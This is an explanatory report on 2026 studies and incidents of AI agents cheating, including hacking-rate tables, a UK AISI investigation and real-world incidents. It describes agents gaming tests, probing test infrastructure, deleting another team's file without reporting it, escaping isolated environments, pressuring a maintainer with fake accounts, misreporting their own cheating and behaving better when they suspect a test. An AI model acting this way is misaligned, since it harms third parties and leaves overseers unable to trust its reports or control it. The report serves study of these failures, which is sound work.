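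One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Differences in alignment training may explain this, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and reports that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 in a related study. That study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), tested 14 models on coding tasks in which they used a cheating teammate's code as a reference. Most of the open models rarely copied hacks, but copying one takes skill as well as willingness, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is honest.

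Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Developers should also test models in teams, because several of Vaid's models would look fairly trustworthy if tested only alone.

### Hacking rates in released models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, began publishing hacking rates for released models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company has tested 20 models and keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

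Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent can fail by tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

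| Model | Developer | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences at the top mean little. An agent that cheated in one of five runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%. One that cheated in all five runs of one scenario, and never in the others, would score 4%. A rate of about 4% could therefore come from rare lapses in many situations or a consistent failure in one, which call for different precautions. The uncertainty is also large, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal.

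The difference between 4% and 63% is far too large to be sampling error. Some of the most capable models have the lowest rates, so frequent hacking isn't an unavoidable result of building a capable agent. The tests are also valuable because an outside company, Gray Swan, ran them, while most public safety data comes from developers. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI companies.

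But the rates can't show why one model hacks less than another. The models differ in their pretraining, the quality of their training tasks, the amount of reinforcement learning and much else. A company might get a low rate by rewarding honesty, by repairing loopholes so that training never rewards hacking, or by fine-tuning on good examples.

### Cheating on cybersecurity tasks

The companies with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests did less well in an investigation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its results in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined had attempted to cheat. AISI examined five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

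In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules allow it to attack only certain targets. AISI counted a model as cheating if it took a shortcut that broke a rule or went beyond the task's scope, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the exercise, and probed the testing software in case it leaked the answer. No prompt encouraged them to cheat.

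One task was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model working on it tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

AISI used another language model to look for cheating, then checked how many known cases it missed. Because this monitor can miss cheating, the reported rates are minimum estimates. When asked, the tested models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

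More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI takes this as a sign that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly influence how often models cheat. That is encouraging for efforts to train models not to cheat, although AISI warns that this may not be easy, given that developers have known about the problem for more than a year.

Clear instructions reduce cheating here too, but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt. With the ordinary prompt, models completed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet eight models still completed tasks by cheating. The prompts also increased cheating in four models, and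 some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

These findings don't contradict Gray Swan's. AISI studied earlier models, and the limits of a model's permission may be less clear when its task is to break into a computer. AISI also counted attempts at any point in a long task, including unsuccessful ones. Together, the results show that a low rate of cheating on one kind of work is not a general measure of honesty.

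### Incidents in 2026

A model's cheating in a controlled test usually affects only its score, but in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face it affected another company. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, according to Faisal.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI had noticed agents taking unexpected actions and leaving their test environments as early as May. Outside investigators had six days to review the messages and 1,300 transcripts, and focused on 7 to 13 July, so their account may not cover everything that led up to the attack.

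*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a separate UK safety evaluation, which found agents using both companies' models taking unauthorized actions online.

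That October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a closer study of one of its own incidents. During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. The test gave the model internet access and ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so it didn't reflect ordinary use.

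When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked no less often. Yet when AISI asked it separately, it often classed such an attack as harmful. The model could apparently recognise the right answer without acting on it, which is a serious problem for any training method that developers check mainly by asking models questions.

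Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits missed serious misalignment. The audits might have tested the wrong situations, or the models might have behaved better because they recognised the tests. Either would make a good audit result weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Incidents in everyday use are harder to count. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents from programming sites and discussion forums. It lists 3,607 reports, of which a language model classified 217, or 6%, as reward hacking. Many more reports described agents that were overeager (1,566) or took destructive actions (622). About 41% of all incidents did no real damage, and 3.4% caused severe harm.

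Nobody has verified these reports or knows how many uneventful tasks there were for each complaint. People also can't report a hack they haven't noticed. The reports are useful evidence of the kinds of failure people encounter, but they can't show how common those failures are or whether training is reducing them.

### Fewer alarms from a model that is harder to monitor

A developer can look for hacking in its own models' everyday work. OpenAI did this using simulated coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor. OpenAI also built some of its alignment tests after training the model, which reduces the risk that training had prepared the model for them.

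However, OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, so a drop in detected misbehaviour may not mean the model misbehaves less. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80 of those cases, but it catches only 40 cases from a newer model. If the monitor still catches 80% of cases, the newer model has misbehaved 50 times, half as often as the older one. If it now catches only 40%, the newer model has misbehaved 100 times, as often as the older one.

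These numbers are only an illustration. GPT-6 Astra may well behave better than earlier models, but we can't tell how much better from the number of flags alone. OpenAI advises readers to consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting the results.

Gray Swan's rates have a similar limitation. The best recent models rarely hack in ways that its tests can detect, which is an achievement, since users benefit from an agent that doesn't tamper with tests or other people's files. But a reward-seeking model would have reason to behave well in any scenario that looked like an evaluation, so the rates can't show what a model does when it believes nobody is checking.

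In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked the software project less often than Mythos 5 did, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become less willing to harm people, better at recognising an artificial situation, or both.

Developers could learn more by comparing models that differ only in their rewards. OpenAI already has two such models, the trait-trained model and a control trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness. Testing both in Vaid's team experiments, or in replays of real coding sessions with no obvious sign of a test, would show whether rewarding good traits makes a difference when a colleague has just cheated successfully.
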